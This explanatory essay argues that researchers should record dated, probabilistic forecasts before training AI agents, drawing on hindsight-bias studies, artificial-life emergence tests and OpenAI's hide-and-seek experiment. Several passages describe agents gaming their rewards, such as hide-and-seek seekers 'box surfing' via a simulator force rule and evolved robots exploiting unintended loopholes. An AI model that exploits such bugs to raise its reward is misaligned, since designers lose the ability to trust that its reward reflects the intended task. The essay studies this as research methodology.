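# Forecasting what AI agents will learn before training them, as a measure of surprise

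## What a claim of surprise needs

Forecasting learned behaviour means writing down, before an AI system is trained, what people think it will learn to do. Researchers seldom do this. More often they train a system, watch what it does, and then report that the behaviour surprised them. Such a report is a claim about what they believed before the result, and they usually make it from memory. To check it, a reader needs a record, made before the result, of what the researchers believed and how strongly they believed it.

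### How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote

Many of the best-known claims of surprise come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a choice of action, or into probabilities over the possible actions. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward the agent can expect, which textbooks commonly write as

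J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A training run is one complete execution of this process with fixed settings. A project usually includes many runs, because researchers change the settings, fix faults in the simulator and repeat runs with different random starting values.

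The reward formula does not specify a strategy. A designer who wants an agent to play chess might set the reward at +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. That rule includes nothing about pins, sacrifices or openings, so if the agent comes to use them, it is because games in which it used them ended better. Behaviour that training produced, rather than a programmer writing it in, is called learned behaviour. Even a toy environment with 100 distinguishable situations and four actions in each allows 4¹⁰⁰ fixed policies, roughly 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and a great many of them may earn the same reward. A designer can therefore know every line of the code and still fail to foresee what the agent will do.

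Self-play, in which agents train against copies or earlier versions of themselves, makes the forecast harder still. The reward rule stays the same, but how much reward a policy earns depends on its opponent, which is also learning. A defence that works early in the run fails once attackers learn to beat it, which gives defenders a reason to learn a new one. To predict where the run will end, a forecaster has to predict this sequence of adaptations. For example, the seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek environment learned "box surfing", riding on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters. This was worth learning only because the hiders had already learned to build shelters.

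### Four questions inside the word "surprising"

When researchers call a learned behaviour surprising, they may mean different things. The same behaviour can be much more or less surprising depending on who is judging it, what information they have, when they judge it, and the level at which they describe it.

The people who built an environment know its rules in detail, but they designed it with some behaviour in mind and may find it hard to imagine others. Outside specialists lack that detailed knowledge but are not attached to the intended behaviour. It is useful to separate designer forecasts, which are dated predictions by the builders, from outside forecasts, which are dated predictions by people who did not work on the project and have seen only a stated description of it. The claim that "nobody expected this" covers both groups, though it is often based only on what the builders expected.

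What the forecasters knew about the agents and the simulator matters just as much. A behaviour might reasonably get a probability of 1% from someone who has read a one-page description and 60% from someone who has watched forty earlier runs. If the designers don't know that a fault in the physics code lets agents pass through walls, their surprise when an agent does so is largely about the code. Had they known about the fault, they might have predicted the behaviour with confidence.

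A researcher's expectations can also change during a project. They can hold one view before the first run, another after a pilot, and a third halfway through the main run, when a half-formed version of the strategy is already visible. "We did not expect this" may be true of their view before the first run but no longer true by the middle of the main run.

The level of description causes the most trouble, because a researcher can change it without noticing. Suppose a team trains simulated footballers with a reward for winning matches, and the side that is ahead learns to hold the ball in a corner until time runs out. Before the run, the designers might have given 70% to "the leading side will waste time" and 2% to "the leading side will pin the ball against the left-hand corner flag". A detailed description can never be more probable than a general one that covers it, and with enough detail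 any result becomes improbable. Any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses has a chance of about one in a million, yet an ordinary sequence surprises no one. Researchers who choose their description after the run can therefore make almost any behaviour look foreseen or unforeseen. To prevent this, they have to fix a list of possible outcomes beforehand, including "something else", and ask forecasters to spread their probability over it. They can then grade the forecasts with a formula called a scoring rule.

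### What happens to remembered expectations

If researchers answer the four questions from memory after they know the outcome, they may overstate how predictable it was. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called hindsight bias, since the 1970s.

One early study put people in nearly the same position as a researcher recalling an old expectation. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people for the probabilities of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their predictions as well as they could. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted in 2003) reports that people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and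 lower ones to events they believed had not. Too many of the events that people had originally rated as extremely unlikely or impossible did occur, so the original forecasts contained plenty of surprises, but the remembered forecasts contained almost none.

The main experiments in the same paper separate the effect of knowing an outcome from ordinary forgetting. Fischhoff had students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and give the probability of each of four possible outcomes in light of the passage. A "Before" group read only the passage. Four "After" groups read the same passage with a final sentence that reported one of the outcomes as true, so three of these groups received a false report. For the Gurkha war, with 20 English-speaking students in each group, the average probabilities were as follows.

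| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff used four events and gave two of them to a second set of students, which yielded 24 such comparisons. Telling students that an outcome had happened raised the average probability they gave it in all 24, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Measured in odds, the increase was largest for the outcomes that the Before groups had thought least likely, which are the ones that anyone studying surprise would most want people to remember correctly.

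Telling people to disregard the outcome helped little. In another experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and were asked to answer as if they hadn't. Their probabilities for the reported outcome still exceeded those of the Before groups by 9.2 points on average. In a version with another 94 students, those who had learned an outcome had to guess the answers of students who had not. They overestimated the probability those students gave the reported outcome by 8.7 points. This last result is relevant to readers of AI papers who call a behaviour obvious, and to authors who describe what the field expected.

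The students also viewed the evidence differently when they rated each fact in the passage for relevance on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 4.28 among Hebrew-speaking students who knew no outcome and 5.78 among those who believed that the British had won. A similar change could plausibly happen after a training run. Once researchers know that an agent exploited some feature of its environment, that feature stands out in the description, and they may find it hard to remember how many other features once looked equally important.

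Some of this adjustment could be rational. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Four draws, with the ball put back each time, produce two of each colour, so the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimate should rise (to 4/7, or 57%, if every mixture was equally likely at the start). An observer who now says 57% has learned something about the urn, but would be wrong to claim that 57% was the right forecast before the fifth draw, or that they had held it then. Similarly, designers who watch an agent discover a strategy should expect that strategy more in the next run, but their new expectation doesn't show what they expected in the last one.

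Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, applied the question to scientific results. They noted that people often judge how informative a study is by whether its results surprised them, and they thought that dismissing a study because its findings were predictable was open to dispute. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) describe the 1977 study's design in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*. All participants read how certain experiments worked. A hindsight group then saw the actual results, while a foresight group considered the same results as hypothetical. The hindsight group found the results less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked the hindsight group to explain how the opposite result could have happened, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

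Later work supports the effect on average but casts doubt on its size and generality. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, which varied with people's familiarity with the task and the kind of outcome information they received. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated both classic designs. According to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an atlas of replications, the repeat of Fischhoff's "answer as if you did not know" experiment had 890 participants and gave an average effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation. For the repeat of the Slovic and Fischhoff experiment, with 608 participants, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives d = 0.40. If the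 answers follow a normal distribution, d = 0.40 means that a randomly chosen member of the hindsight group shows more of the bias than a randomly chosen member of the foresight group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

FORRT also lists two unsuccessful replications of the 1975 paper, from 2024 and 2025. Munnich and colleagues gave descriptions of four psychological studies to 112 online workers and then to 166 students. They compared people who did not know the results, people who did, and people who had also read an explanation. Two of the sixteen comparisons, on surprise and on the expected success of a repeat study, were statistically significant. This may be because everyone had to explain an alternative outcome just before giving the ratings, which the researchers suspect removed the bias. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive,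 and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, did reproduce the bias, both in people's memory of their own judgments and between separate groups. But they also found that participants' probabilities came down again when they received foresight instructions after hindsight ones, so how the question is asked seems to matter.

Even if memory makes outcomes look more expected than they were, researchers who still report surprise were not necessarily very surprised at the time. There is evidence that the feeling of surprise does not accurately reflect the earlier forecast. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them than before, yet they also misremembered their earlier expectations as closer to what had happened. Researchers also have an incentive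 to report surprise, because an unexpected result makes a better paper and a better headline. Memory may therefore reduce the surprise they report while the wish for an interesting result increases it, and readers cannot tell from the finished paper which effect was larger.

Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their past perspective might. Few of these experiments involved scientists judging their own work. One that did, by Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), studied researchers presenting posters at scientific meetings. In a passage Rubin quotes in his newsletter, they report no support for a link between preregistration and hindsight bias, and add that the literature has overestimated how general the bias is. The size of the bias among AI researchers is therefore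 unknown. Correcting their memories of what they expected would require knowing it, which is a reason to record their forecasts instead. A record also shows what they expected even if it doesn't change how they feel about the result.

### Forecasts, analysis plans and registered reports

Forecasting and preregistration are easy to confuse because both put something on record before a result exists. A forecast states what will happen and, to be of much use, how probable it is. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes preregistration in its usual scientific sense as declaring an analysis plan before carrying it out. Researchers fill in a form on a platform such as OSF or AsPredicted, stating their hypotheses, sampling plan, exclusions, measures and statistical models, and the platform issues a time-stamped document. The form can be complete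 without including any probabilities. For example, "We predict that agents in condition A will cooperate more" gives the direction of the expected effect, but not whether the researchers thought it nearly certain or barely more likely than not.

A forecast also needs a plan for judging it. If designers give "tool use" a 20% chance but do not say what will count as tool use, who will decide, or which runs they will examine, they can later judge the forecast in whichever way suits them. Measuring surprise therefore requires both the predictions and the plan, in one dated record that nobody can alter.

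In a registered report, unlike in preregistration, reviewers assess the research protocol before the experiment, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the outcome, provided that the researchers follow the protocol. Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains the difference in a column for the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The promise to publish matters for claims of surprise because it reduces the advantage that a startling result has over a dull one, but it does not require anyone to state a probability.

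Machine learning has adopted these customs only to a limited extent. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, where reviewers judged proposals before the authors had results. Gundersen found that eighteen of the twenty highest-ranked AI journals encouraged authors to share code and data, but none supported registered reports. His newest reference dates from 2019, so the count may be out of date. He saw no good case against the format, although he thought it unsuitable for theoretical work, exploratory experiments and ideas that researchers want to publish quickly. Most conferences also review each paper only once, against a single deadline, which is a practical obstacle to registered reports.

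Hofman and colleagues propose a protocol that fits the way people build predictive models. Before any training, researchers state the question, the outcome variable, the input features, how they will split the data, the measures of success and the baselines. After training, but before they touch the test data, they record the final method and its details. Without this record, a team could choose how to frame its results after seeing them. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a model that predicted whether a social-media post would get at least ten re-posts was right almost 100% of the time, while a model that predicted the number of re-posts from the same data explained about 35% of the variation. A team could use the first result to present re-posting as highly predictable, or the second to present it as mostly unpredictable.

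In a small trial that Jessica Hullman reports in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, six doctoral students in machine learning applied the protocol to predicting depression in teenagers. Several needed reminders to be specific about measures and data transformations. When asked what they would have done if the test results had disappointed them, half described steps that could have made their performance estimates invalid unless they reported them in full, such as adjusting the model and testing it again on the same data. One student realised that his earlier research, which identified certain behaviours in transformer models (the kind of neural network behind current language models), would have been hard to preregister because it was exploratory.

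That objection applies fully to learned behaviour. Researchers who start a self-play run to see what emerges often have no hypothesis to test, and Gundersen would exclude their work from registered reports for that reason. They can still make a forecast, because they can assign probabilities to a list of outcomes without favouring a theory. A forecaster with very little idea of what will happen can express that uncertainty by spreading probability widely or by giving a large share to "something else".

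A time stamp cannot show what the forecasters already knew. Another of the six students pointed out that people could lie about whether they had already experimented with the data, and Hullman grants that the protocol remains an honour system. With training runs, forecasters can have prior knowledge without anyone lying, because designers nearly always try out an environment before the run they write up. A forecast made after watching those trials is not comparable to one made without them, so the record has to list which runs each forecaster had seen.

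## The artificial-life test that made surprise a criterion

Researchers in artificial life build lifelike systems, in software, robots or chemicals, and watch how they behave. In the 1990s they often called the results "emergent", meaning roughly that simple parts had together produced something nobody had programmed directly. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère objected that their colleagues used the word too freely. Researchers who see simulated creatures do something odd may call it "emergent behaviour" without looking for the cause, whereas a programmer would look for the bug if a bank's accounting program misbehaved. The three proposed a test that a system would have to pass before being called emergent, and they made the observer's surprise one of the conditions.

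### Design, observation and surprise

The test involves a designer and an observer, and has three clauses.

- Design: the designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L1.
- Observation: the observer knows the design fully, but describes the large-scale behaviour of the running system, over a period of time, in a language L2.
- Surprise: L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the interactions programmed in L1 and the behaviour observed in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who therefore experiences surprise.

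A "language" here is a vocabulary for describing the system, not necessarily a programming language. Ronald and colleagues' examples include Langton's ant, which moves one cell at a time over a grid of black and white cells. If the ant lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. If it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. These rules belong to L1. On an all-white grid, the first four moves take the ant round a small square. The fifth brings it to a cell it has already painted black, so it turns left, and its path soon becomes hard to predict by eye.

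L2 describes patterns that extend over tens of thousands of moves. In those terms, the ant eventually builds a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that continues indefinitely in one direction. Nothing in the rules refers to a strip or a direction. Ronald and colleagues knew the rules but still found the highway surprising, and they classified it as emergent.

Ronald and colleagues did not consider a robot's wall-following emergent. The robot's designer had given it two behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles. The roboticist Luc Steels had called the wall-following emergent because the robot did not explicitly sense or use the fact that it was keeping an equal distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues accepted that the language of design differed from the language of observation, but they thought that anyone who knew about the two simpler behaviours could readily deduce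 the wall-following.

In this test, observers are surprised when they can't see how the rules produce a result, even if they predicted it. Someone who has watched the ant build its highway twenty times will expect it to do so again, but may still have no idea why. The highway would then pass the emergence test, although a forecast made before the twenty-first run would show almost no surprise. Conversely, an observer may give an outcome a 2% chance, see it occur, and understand it at once.

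### How long the surprise lasts

Ronald and colleagues admit that people are easily surprised, so they do not treat a moment's amazement as decisive. They consider how "evanescent" the surprise is, meaning how easily the observer can close the gap between L1 and L2. If the observer can connect the rules to the behaviour after a few minutes' thought, the system no longer qualifies for the label. They do not say how much time or effort making that connection must take for a system to qualify.

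A year later, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper divided surprise into three grades. Classical engineers want "unsurprise". An engineer who lays out a motel from prefabricated rooms can use theory to predict how the building will turn out, and wants to eliminate any surprise. "Unsurprising surprise" stays within well-defined bounds. An engineer who trains a neural network to recognise faces expects it to work, but can't explain its success in terms of neurons and connection weights. Ronald and Sipper compare this to planning one's own surprise birthday party. "Surprising surprise" takes the observer completely aback. In their invented example, a face scanner recognises 98.5% of faces in laboratory tests but only 2.3% on its first day at city hall, where the lighting is different.

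These grades combine two questions, whether the observer can explain the behaviour and whether it fell outside what they expected. The scanner's engineer could not explain the network in L1 terms even when it worked. The first day is so shocking because the earlier figure of 98.5% serves as a stated expectation, against which anyone can compare the result. Ronald and Sipper do not explain how to set the "well-defined bounds" in other cases. A list of outcomes fixed beforehand could supply them. A result on the list, even an unlikely one, would be an unsurprising surprise, and a result that fell under "something else" would be a surprising surprise.

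### Whose surprise, and when

The designer and the observer may be the same person. This makes the test easy to use but hard to check, since a designer who wants the emergence label only has to report amazement. Designers have a reason to want the label, which Ronald and colleagues call a great attention grabber. In their case studies, Ronald and colleagues act as the observers and decide each case by saying whether they felt surprised.

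They also already knew what these systems did when they gave their verdicts in 1999. Craig Reynolds had published his simulated flock of birds in 1987, and the ant and the wall-following robot had appeared in print by 1994. Hindsight bias could therefore have affected the verdicts, and no record shows what they would have predicted from the rules alone.

The flock also shows that a system can stop counting as emergent. Each bird follows three rules: avoid crowding its neighbours, steer toward their average heading, and move toward their average position. When the flock meets an obstacle, it parts smoothly and reunites on the other side. Ronald and colleagues consider this a clear case of emergence at the time of publication, but suggest that it may no longer pass the test because the technique has become so common in computer graphics. The observers' experience had changed, while the rules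 and the motion had stayed the same. Calling the flock "emergent" is therefore incomplete without saying who is surprised and when.

The authors reply that they are offering a working label, not a formal definition. They modeled it on the test Alan Turing proposed for machine intelligence in 1950, in which a human judge converses with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. They hope to avoid defining emergence, as Turing avoided defining intelligence. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) call their tool an "emergence tag gun" that sidesteps quibbles over definitions.

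This is a fair answer to critics who want a definition, but the test has a weakness that Turing's does not. Turing's judge guesses at a fact that someone else knows, so an experimenter can count the judge's errors. An observer's report of amazement can't be checked that way. The label is also too informal for how it has been used. In 2000 Ronald and Sipper used the test "in the manner of a definition" and proposed that a company should review its testing more strictly whenever a product contains emergent technology. They also conceded that any solution to a vaguely specified task will be surprising, and will therefore pass.

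The closing discussion of the 1999 paper includes a remedy. Peter Cariani had described emergence as what happens when a system's behaviour deviates from the observer's model of it. Ronald and colleagues remarked that anyone who holds this view would want to write down their expectations beforehand, and that the test might then become "Design (Expectations), Observation, Surprise". They did not develop the idea, and the versions of the test that Ronald and Sipper published in 2000 and 2001 have the original three clauses.

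### Emergence without an observer

The philosopher Mark Bedau had already defined a kind of emergence that does not depend on anyone's feelings. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) considers a system made of small parts whose states change according to a rule. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, such as the starting state, but only by simulating the system step by step.

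Bedau's simplest example is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three of them are. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows irregularly under this rule, throwing off smaller patterns, and settles into a stable state after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run the game. He adds that even an ideal calculator with unlimited knowledge would have to simulate the game, though it would do so faster than we can.

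On this account, a flock remains emergent even after programmers get used to it. The definition is hard to apply because someone has to show that no shortcut exists. Bedau can point to a proof that no general method determines whether an arbitrary Game of Life pattern will ever stabilise, but for the R pentomino he relies on nobody having found a shortcut.

In *A Turing test for emergence*, Boschetti and Gray instead grade emergence by control. Their strongest grade requires a structure that people can influence directly without changing its underlying rules, just as they can ask a friend to play music without reprogramming his cells. But when considering whether a flock qualifies, Boschetti and Gray rely on whether it appears to an observer to have such causal power.

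Weak emergence is a clearer idea than the emergence test, but it does not measure surprise, because people can often forecast what they cannot derive. Most random starting patterns in Life soon produce a glider, a small shape that travels diagonally across the grid. An observer who runs many patterns can use the frequency of gliders as the probability that the next pattern will produce one. Bedau also describes simulated creatures that evolve their own mutation rates. Earlier runs with fixed rates led him to expect that natural selection would drive the rates to between about 0.001 and 0.01, and it did. He counts the result as weakly emergent even though his hypothesis predicted it. Similarly, designers of a training run may be able to say which behaviours are likely even if they cannot work out the learned behaviour without running the system.

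### Surprises without a total

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects surprises from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. In digital evolution, a computer copies candidate solutions with random changes and selects among them. The researcher usually supplies a fitness function, a formula that scores the candidates, and higher-scoring candidates leave more offspring.

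In *Digital Evolution* (2018), a Software Engineering Daily interview with the three lead authors, Jeff Clune traced the project to lab meetings at Michigan State University, where people told stories of surprising results as asides. Researchers repeated these stories without checking the facts, so some may have become exaggerated. The organisers asked the field's mailing lists for cases in which evolution or another kind of optimisation had surprised the researcher, and offered co-authorship for the stories they selected. From 90 submissions, they chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection.

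Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and regard it as subjective. They mention hindsight bias mainly as a reason for readers to be lenient with experimenters who failed to foresee something that now looks obvious. They consider experimenters well placed to report their own surprise, although hindsight bias can affect experimenters too.

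In one anecdote, Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. They used a simulator to evolve the fastest gait for each combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. In one combination, no foot ever touched the ground. The team thought this was impossible, but the search produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Their belief comes close to a forecast because they had laid out the combinations in advance and had a definite opinion about this one. To judge how good their expectations were, a reader would also need to know which other combinations they had thought impossible, and for how many of those the search found no gait.

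Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense whether there were nutrients beneath them and whether to turn, but they could not sense the end of the trail. The researchers therefore expected the best organism to take one step too many and receive a small penalty. In one run, an organism evolved a step counter, stopped exactly at the end, and got a perfect score.

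How surprising this was depends partly on the number of runs, which Lehman and colleagues do not report. Suppose a step counter has a 1% chance of evolving in each run, independently of the others. The chance of seeing at least one in n runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 runs, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A researcher could therefore correctly think a step counter very unlikely in any given run and still have good reason to expect one somewhere in a large project.

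The collection as a whole also can't show how often digital evolution surprises researchers, because the call asked only for surprises and the organisers then chose among them. Calculating a rate would require the total number of runs. Ninety surprises would be 0.9% of 10,000 runs but 0.009% of a million. The number of surprises is uncertain as well, because many researchers probably never answered the call. Clune told Software Engineering Daily that badly chosen reward functions cause trouble almost daily in this field. The true rate could therefore be far lower or far higher than the stories suggest. The stories are good evidence that surprises happen in many kinds of system, but Lehman and colleagues go too far when they write that the anecdotes highlight "how common and widespread" such results are in practice.

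The missing count is also hard to recover from published papers. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers conventionally report their final successful experiments as if they had run no others, which leaves out both failed and uneventful runs.

One anecdote does include a rough count. Richard Lenski and colleagues studied small self-copying programs that could evolve the ability to tell whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. The ability evolved in about half of the replicate populations, so a reader could compare that frequency with a forecast if the team had recorded one. But the researchers were most surprised that several lineages passed through harmful mutations on the way, including two mutations that halved fitness. More replicates would give a better estimate of how often this happens, but wouldn't show how unlikely the team had thought it was.

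Lehman and colleagues leave the question of how common surprise is to future work. They suggest surveying researchers, but acknowledge that a survey would still depend on self-reports. They think going further would probably require expensive measures, such as recording physiological signals while people work. A cheaper option is to ask researchers what they expect before each run and keep every answer, so that uneventful runs are counted too. These records could also test Lehman and colleagues' belief that experienced researchers have better intuitions about digital evolution, because experienced researchers' forecasts should then score better than newcomers' forecasts on the same runs.

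## Hide-and-seek and the strategies its designers expected

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The teams went through six strategies, most of them responses to what the other team had just learned. People still cite the experiment as a case of AI agents doing what their designers had not foreseen. Unlike in most such stories, the designers said what they had expected as well as what they had not. Bowen Baker and six colleagues reported the results in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), and some of them also spoke to journalists. They don't appear to have published any forecast made before the training, so a reader has to reconstruct one from what they said afterwards.

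### The rules of the game

The game takes place in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of solid objects. Researchers later trained agents in the same environment for *SRL* (2023), a paper on large-scale reinforcement learning. According to the paper, the environment contains one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, drag objects, and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents see what is in front of them if nothing blocks the view, and a distance sensor gives them a rough sense of what else is nearby.

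A game lasts 240 moves. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects. Nobody earns any reward during this phase. On each later move, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area receives −10.

No part of the reward depended on touching a box or a ramp. The agents learned by self-play, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). According to Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* (2019), training in the most complex version of the game used 4,000 CPUs and 16 GPUs, and the agents needed three or four days to reach the last strategy.

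### Six strategies in 458 million games

The agents first moved more or less at random. Seekers then learned to chase and hiders learned to run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders started pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them, which made shelters that kept the seekers out. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to move a ramp up to a shelter, climb it and jump in.

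The hiders needed only about 10 million more games to find a defence. During the preparation phase, they moved the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from the shelter, and locked them there. A single hider often could not do both jobs in 96 moves, so one would move and lock the ramps while another prepared the shelter.

By then the agents had played roughly 110 million games. The next new strategy appeared at about 380 million, when the seekers began "box surfing". A seeker would bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, get onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before they built the shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that this response came at 458 million games and that box surfing began at almost 390 million, slightly later than the paper reports.

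The long gap affects how much we can infer from the designers' surprise. Box surfing arrived about 270 million games after ramp defence, nearly two and a half times as long as the first four strategies took together. If a smaller computing budget had made the team stop at 200 million games, they would have seen only four strategies, and their belief that ramp defence would be the last would have looked correct.

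### What the designers said afterwards

Baker and colleagues write that they "originally believed" ramp defence would be the last stage, and that the two strategies that followed surprised them. Quanta Magazine reports that the programmers had predicted hiding, chasing and fort building, and that none of the first four strategies surprised them. In its post about the experiment, OpenAI mentions strategies that "we did not know our environment supported" but does not identify them. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team was not expecting box surfing, and told Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, that it was probably the biggest surprise.

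These statements mostly agree, and they support a verdict on each strategy, with more confidence for some than for others.

| Strategy | Games played when it appeared | What the designers later reported | Did they foresee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Early in training | They had predicted it | Yes |
| Building shelters | About 25 million | They had predicted it | Yes |
| Using ramps | About 100 million | It did not surprise them | Probably |
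| Moving and locking ramps | About 110 million | It did not surprise them, and they thought it would be the last | Probably |
| Box surfing | About 380 million | They did not expect it | No |
| Locking all the boxes | About 458 million | It came after the stage they thought would be the last | No, but it was easy to predict once surfing had begun |

The middle rows include "probably" because people can fail to predict a behaviour and still not be surprised when it happens. Some indirect evidence suggests that the designers did think of ramp use. They put two ramps in the arena, and a ramp has few uses in hide-and-seek except getting over things. They let agents lock ramps as well as boxes. But this is a guess about their thinking, and Quanta Magazine lists only hiding, chasing and forts as predictions.

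The last strategy, locking the boxes, should count as a smaller surprise than the box surfing it counters. Suppose that before training the designers had given box surfing a 2% chance, and had given the hiders an 80% chance of locking the boxes if it appeared. They would then have given a 1.6% chance to seeing both, and that figure is low almost entirely because surfing was unlikely. Once the seekers were surfing, the designers should still have given the defence an 80% chance, since the hiders had already dealt with the ramps in the same way.

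All these statements date from September 2019 or later, when the designers already knew how the run had ended. Hindsight bias would make the early strategies seem more predictable than they had been, so the claim that the team predicted forts needs more caution than it usually gets. The same bias would make box surfing seem less surprising, so faulty memory is a less likely explanation for the team's reported surprise at it. However, the team may have exaggerated that surprise because box surfing made the best story.

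It is also unclear when the team came to believe that ramp defence would be the last strategy. "Originally" suggests that they thought so from the start. Quanta Magazine reports that, after the hiders learned to lock the ramps, the researchers suspected the program had run its course. The World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019), a republished TechCrunch report, places the belief at the same point. Synced links the belief to a different strategy, building sturdier forts from long boxes in a more complex version of the environment.

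Predicting that ramp defence will be the last strategy would be much harder before training than at 150 million games. Before training, a designer has to foresee ramp use and the answer to it, then judge that the seekers will have no reply, while at 150 million games the designer only has to notice that nothing new has happened for a while. A wrong forecast made before training is also less embarrassing, because more things could have gone differently.

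Nor did anyone state how strong the belief was. A designer who gave ramp defence a 55% chance of being last could truthfully claim to believe it, as could one who gave it 99%. Box surfing was among the outcomes that shared the remaining probability, which was 45% for the first designer and 1% for the second. It is also unclear whose belief "we" refers to, since the paper has seven authors and Quanta Magazine describes Baker as one of three researchers who designed and guided the project. Some of the seven might have expected the seekers to find a way round the locked ramps while others did not.

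### The rule that made box surfing possible

Box surfing is possible because an agent moves by applying a force to its own body, and in this environment it can do so even when it is not on the ground. If an agent stands on a box, grabs it and pushes itself forward, the box moves with it.

A person on a crate cannot travel this way. To move forward, they have to push back on the crate with their feet, and the two forces cancel out for the person and crate taken together. In the simulator, the force acts on the agent from outside, as if an invisible hand were pushing it. Let F be that force, m the agent's mass, M the mass of the box, and f the friction between the box and the floor. As long as F is large enough to overcome the friction, the agent and the box accelerate together at

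a = (F − f) / (m + M)

When a person stands on a crate, nothing outside pushes them or the crate, so the crate stays where it is. The designers' everyday experience of standing on boxes would therefore have misled them.

A patient forecaster who knew the rule could have shown that box surfing was possible and would help the seekers, but only by combining the rule with several other facts. The boxes are too tall to climb without a ramp, but seekers can still climb a ramp that the hiders have locked in place. Seekers can drag any unlocked box to the ramp, and an agent can grab a box while standing on it. A seeker on a moving box can reach a shelter and see over its walls. Each of these facts follows from the rules or from a short test in the simulator.

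That still would not show that the agents would learn it. Reinforcement learning builds on actions that have already earned reward, and half of this sequence earns very little. A seeker that drags a box to a distant ramp and leaves it there gains nothing and loses moves it could have used for searching. The agents have to perform most of the sequence by chance before training can reinforce it, which may be why box surfing took so long to appear. A forecaster who was certain that it was possible could still reasonably have thought it unlikely within 500 million games.

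Telling a forecaster about this one rule would also give them a hint. The designers had access to the whole simulator, which contained many details that might have mattered. A forecaster given only one detail will assume that it is important, much as Fischhoff's students gave more weight to facts that fitted the outcome they had heard. A fairer test would give one group of forecasters the full description of the environment and a second group the same description with a note pointing out the force rule. Both groups would estimate the chance that seekers get past locked ramps. If only the second group thought it likely, the designers probably overlooked something in their own code. If neither group did, the difficulty was in working out the rule's consequences or judging whether the agents would find them.

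Writers disagree about whether box surfing was a strategy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as exploiting a bug in the physics simulator, the World Economic Forum article calls it an "unintended feature", and Baker and colleagues count it as one of six stages of strategy. Forecasters need to know which view the judges will take, because someone who gives 5% to "a new seeker strategy" may be leaving out physics glitches, and might have given 30% if the question had included them.

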